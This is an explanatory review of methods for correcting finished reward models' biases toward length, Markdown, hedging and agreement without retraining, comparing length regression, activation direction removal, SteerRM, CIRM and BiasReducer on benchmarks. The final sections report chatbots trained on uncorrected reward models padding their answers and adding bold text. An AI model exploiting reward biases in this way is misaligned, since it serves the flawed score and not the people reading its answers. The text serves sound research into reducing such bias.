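Developers can weaken some of a finished reward model's biases without retraining it. Some corrections adjust only the scores, while others change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a response. These methods work best on length, Markdown and stock hedges. They can also overcorrect and create the opposite bias.

### Subtracting the average effect of length

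The crudest correction is a fixed penalty, such as 0.001 points per character. It would make matters worse for the newer reward models that already penalize padding. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the effect of length from the scores themselves:

corrected score = original score − average score of responses of similar length

The method estimates the average score at each length by fitting a line to the scores of responses near that length, giving the closest ones the most weight. The resulting curve can therefore rise steeply for short answers and level off for long ones.

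In this invented example, 50-word responses average 1.0 points and 200-word responses average 2.5.

| Request | Answer | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a capital city | Correct | 50 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Name a capital city | Wrong and padded | 200 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Fix a failing program | Incomplete | 50 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Fix a failing program | Complete | 200 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

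The correction fixes the first ranking but makes the second one wrong. A 200-word answer now ranks above a 50-word one only if its uncorrected score is more than 1.5 points higher, even when the request calls for 200 words. The method assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average, so it treats any real advantage of longer answers as bias.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.1 points, with larger gains for the more biased models. The method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so Huang and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-4 as a judge. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, the source of the length-adjusted win rates in earlier sections, similarly estimates how a chatbot would fare without the differences in length.

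Both adjustments learn one pattern from many prompts, and that pattern may not hold for an individual prompt. Fein and colleagues tested the length regression on open-ended requests, with 64 answers to each. Across all answers, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

A likely reason is that some prompts get answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. The regression counts this difference between prompts as part of the length bonus, so the correction subtracts too much when comparing two answers to the same prompt. For the three Skywork models, the correction changed the correlation between length and score within a prompt from slightly positive to negative. On math problems, it pushed four of the five models toward longer answers, perhaps because harder problems have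 longer solutions and lower scores. Best-of-n sampling and most reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt matters more than the correlation across prompts.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the activations instead. Just before it outputs a score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. For hedges, the method works as follows:

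1. Write many answers twice, with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" at the start.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record h for each.
3. Average the lists for the hedged answers, average those for the direct answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it p, the direction of hedging.
4. When scoring a new response, measure how far h points along p and remove that part:

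h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The strength α is normally 1, which removes the whole component.

Suppose a reward model represented each answer as two numbers and scored it as the first minus the second. A plain "Canberra" is (3, 0) and scores 3, a hedged "Canberra" is (3, 2) and scores 1, and a plain "Sydney" is (1.5, 0) and scores 1.5. The hedging direction is (0, 1). Removing it turns the hedged "Canberra" into (3, 0), so the correct answer now scores higher than the wrong one.

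For length, the researchers used padded and concise versions of correct math solutions. The table shows each model before and after the corrections. The hedging figures are averages over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Padded correct beats wrong | Hedged correct beats plain wrong | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 84% → 47% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
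| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56% → 76% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 68% → 76% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71% → 81% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68% → 70% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

DeBERTa's fall from 84% to 47% is a successful correction, because without its preference for padding the model chooses at about chance. The same procedure reduced the newer models' penalty on padding, because removing the direction removes its effect on the score, whether that effect is a bonus or a penalty.

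The average penalty of 22.6 points on hedged correct answers almost disappeared. The corrected models also began to score hedges differently depending on whether they could identify the correct answer. The next table shows how often each model scored the hedged version of the correct answer higher than the plain one.

| Reward model | Questions it ranked correctly | Questions it ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
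| DeBERTa | 30% → 41% | 46% → 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5% → 28% | 26% → 67% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1% → 37% | 9% → 61% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3% → 32% | 9% → 52% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% → 35% | 6% → 61% |

After the correction, every model usually scored the plain version higher on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged version higher on questions it had ranked wrongly. This is only roughly what a good reward model should do. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, barely favored the hedged version on questions it had ranked wrongly, and on math it still favored the plain version.

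These tests used the same hedging sentence that defined the direction, so the results are weak evidence about other wording. To check more broadly, the researchers looked at 257 comparisons in RewardBench 2 where the correction changed the model's choice. GPT-5.1 rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much uncertainty each response expressed. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.3 and the previously preferred ones 2.4, so the correction carries over modestly to other wording. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% with the length correction.

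Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. For the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, full removal raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength removal did not harm Skywork-Llama-8B.

The length correction did better than the length regression when each reward model had to pick the best of 64 answers:

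| Method | Length correlation within a prompt, open-ended | Length correlation within a prompt, math | Accuracy of the chosen math answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.10 | 0.08 | 62.1% |
| Length regression | 0.12 | 0.10 | 61.2% |
| Direction removal | 0.04 | 0.01 | 62.8% |

Nearly all of the gain in math accuracy came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Removing the remaining length bias from the other four models changed their accuracy by 0.2 points or less. On open-ended requests, after adjusting for length, the responses chosen by the corrected model beat those chosen by the original slightly more than half the time for four of the five models, and 46% of the time for the AllenAI model.

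### Why agreement and model-specific style resist

The same method failed on sycophancy. To find the direction, Fein and colleagues compared answers that agreed with a user's suggestion to answers that disagreed. But a user's suggestion may be right, and agreeing with a correct user produces much the same activations in the model as agreeing with a mistaken one. A simple classifier trained to use the activations to tell the two apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For length, the scores ranged from 0.84 to 1.

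Removing the agreement direction also removed helpful agreement. On math questions that the AllenAI model would otherwise have gotten wrong, it accepted a user's correct suggestion 96% of the time before the removal and 28% after. On questions it could answer, it sided with mistaken users 89% of the time after the removal, up from 76%.

The researchers also classify the preference for text typical of particular language models as resistant. They argue that one direction can't capture this style because it is mixed up with content and varies from prompt to prompt, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their classifier detected the style only moderately well (0.66 to 0.85), and removing a single direction lowered its scores to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length. These scores measure only how well the style can be detected, so they don't show whether the model still rewards it.

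### Switching off formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets a reward model's response to Markdown by setting some features of a sparse autoencoder to zero. The method needs no new training because it uses autoencoders that other researchers built for the underlying language model. To find the features, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and a copy of each without it. They ranked features by how much more strongly, and how consistently, they responded to the Markdown version, then set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

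Most of the candidate features were in the second to fourth layers of the network, which mainly process the surface of the text. One responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose by an average of 7.3 points, with gains from 3.4 to 10.3. Wang, Donoway and Murfet give a figure of 13.2 points for SteerRM, which is outside this range. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on Easy and by about 1 point on Normal.

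Features found in one reward model also work in others, though often with larger side effects. Sun and colleagues took the features found in a Skywork model and switched them off in five other models. Hard scores rose in all five, but average accuracy over the three splits fell in four of them. The most extreme case was Tulu, whose Hard score rose from 33.9% to 62.3% while its Easy score fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Switching off features found in Tulu itself changed the scores much less, to 44.2% and 86.4%.

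They also tried a simpler method, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer they edited. The Skywork model's Hard score rose to 81.5%, but its Easy score fell to 20.8% and its Normal score to 54%. They conclude that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, which goes too far, because their simpler method subtracts the same amount from every response, even those without Markdown. Fein and colleagues' method removes only as much of the direction as a response contains, and it worked without an autoencoder.

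*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons. It finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the prompt. It then fixes each neuron's activity at its median, so it no longer varies between responses. The edit affected 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and less than 0.1% in the other, FsfairX.

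### The corrections on the same test

The CIRM study also tested a fixed length penalty and the length regression on RM-Bench, so the results can be compared directly. The SteerRM rows are averages over its six models.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM (2B) | Fixed length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM (2B) | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
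| GRM (2B) | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| Six Llama-based models | None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Six Llama-based models | SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |

The length regression almost eliminated GRM's gap between Easy and Hard, and its scores all ended up between 67% and 70%. It overcorrected FsfairX, which now scores 20 points higher when the correct answer is the plainer one, so its preference for polish has become a preference for plainness. A developer who looked only at FsfairX's Hard score of 80.1% would mistake this for the best result in the table.

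Part of the original Easy score came from rewarding style, so removing the bias should lower it. The CIRM study instead counts the drop on Easy as damage and presents CIRM's stable scores as an advantage. But CIRM left a gap of nearly 40 points between Easy and Hard in both reward models, which means it hardly changed their preference for polish.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

These methods all apply the same correction everywhere. *BiasReducer*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, instead picks up to four corrections for each new dataset. It chooses from corrections prepared in advance for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

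The method changes only the reward model's last layer, which multiplies the numbers in h by a list of weights, w, and adds them up. For an attribute with direction p, the new weights are

w′ = w − λ(w · p)p

With a last layer of this kind, changing the weights gives the same scores as removing the direction from h with α equal to λ. The two methods differ in how they find the direction and how much of it they remove. *BiasReducer* trains an autoencoder on preference pairs so that each attribute is tracked by its own feature, and uses the direction in which h varies with that feature. It then chooses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two points.

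For a new dataset, the program ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. This doesn't require data on which responses people preferred.

One of the tests, Arena-StyleConflict, contains 1,000 pairs of responses that people voted on in Chatbot Arena. In each pair, one response is at least 30% longer and has at least as much Markdown, but the voter chose the other one. The second column of results covers seven kinds of superficial bias from the benchmark by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, which includes the test of spurious detail described earlier. All figures are averages over five reward models.

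| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Superficial biases | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.5% | 67.0% | 32.8% |
| Further training with *RRM*'s method | 56.8% | 71.6% | 37.6% |
| *BiasReducer*, one correction | 58.7% | 73.0% | 48.5% |
| *BiasReducer*, up to four corrections | 60.8% | 73.9% | 50.8% |

*BiasReducer* beat further training on average, though not for every model. The gains on Arena-StyleConflict are hard to interpret, because a program that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. The test has no matching set in which people preferred the longer response, and the study doesn't report the Easy split of RM-Bench. A reversed bias like FsfairX's could therefore go unnoticed, although the two-point limit on lost accuracy offers some protection.

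A higher benchmark score after a correction doesn't show that the correction removed the bias it is named after. For one reward model, the correction labeled "sycophancy" raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by 11 points, although RM-Bench varies length and formatting and doesn't test agreement with users. The "sycophancy" direction probably also captures a good deal of polish.

### Policies trained on the corrected scores

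Two of these studies report training policies with several kinds of correction, and the policies generally wrote shorter answers. The CIRM study used corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to about 60,000 prompts, and then trained chatbots with DPO. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FsfairX as the reward model:

| Correction | Average length | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | MT Bench grade |
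|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,968 | 32.1% | 26.1% | 7.34 |
| None | 2,368 | 49.7% | 37.8% | 7.64 |
| Fixed length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9% | 44.0% | 7.60 |
| Length regression | 1,929 | 47.1% | 43.1% | 7.44 |
| CIRM | 2,345 | 51.2% | 39.5% | 7.62 |

The two length corrections kept the answers from getting longer. They raised the length-adjusted win rate and lowered the unadjusted one. The better measure depends on whether the missing text was useful, which can't be determined from a GPT-4 judge's ratings because the judge may itself favor length. Huang and colleagues also reported higher length-adjusted win rates for all four combinations of chatbot and reward model they trained.

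Correcting for length can reduce other formatting too. When Gemma-2-9b-it was trained with the uncorrected FsfairX, the average number of bold markers in its answers rose from 14.8 to 18.6. The average was 14.2 after training with the length regression, and 18.4 after training with CIRM, which targets bold text directly.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small chatbots by reinforcement learning, using RM-Mistral-7B both uncorrected and with up to four corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the chatbots' answers to 100 new prompts and was told not to reward length, formatting or disclaimers.

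| Chatbot | Reward model | Quality (out of 10) | Needlessly long answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 58% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 55% | 291 |

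The corrected reward model prevented most of the padding. Quality was about the same or slightly better, but with only 100 prompts, a difference of 0.24 could easily be chance. Neither study reports how often the trained chatbots hedged, so it is unknown whether removing a reward model's penalty on hedges would lead a chatbot to admit doubt more often or only to add "I'm not entirely sure" to everything.

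### Features that these methods leave alone

| Method | Features targeted | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Length regression | Length, with a further test on Markdown | A batch of scored responses; 300,000 take 30 seconds on one ordinary processor |
| Direction removal | Length, hedges, confidence labels, position of the answer | Several hundred example questions and access to the activations |
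| SteerRM | Markdown, with a further test on politeness | 500 pairs and an existing sparse autoencoder for the same base model |
| CIRM | Length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks, copied words | 500 examples and 100 trial settings |
| *BiasReducer* | Length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, sycophancy | About 67,000 preference pairs |

The five methods mostly correct for length and formatting, probably because a program can count words and asterisks. None corrects for vagueness, jargon, formality, neutrality, disclaimers or refusals.

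The gap looks easy to fill for disclaimers and formality. A developer could add the same unnecessary disclaimer to several hundred answers, or have a language model rewrite them in a formal tone, and then remove the resulting direction, as Fein and colleagues did for hedges. The main risk is that needless disclaimers might share a direction with useful ones, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

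A preference for vagueness is harder to correct by removing a direction. A vague version of an answer contains less information than the original, so the difference between the two includes specificity, which a good reward model should reward. Removing that direction might stop the model from rewarding detail at all, much as removing agreement made the AllenAI model ignore users who were right. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead reduced the preference for vague answers by training the reward models further on new pairs.
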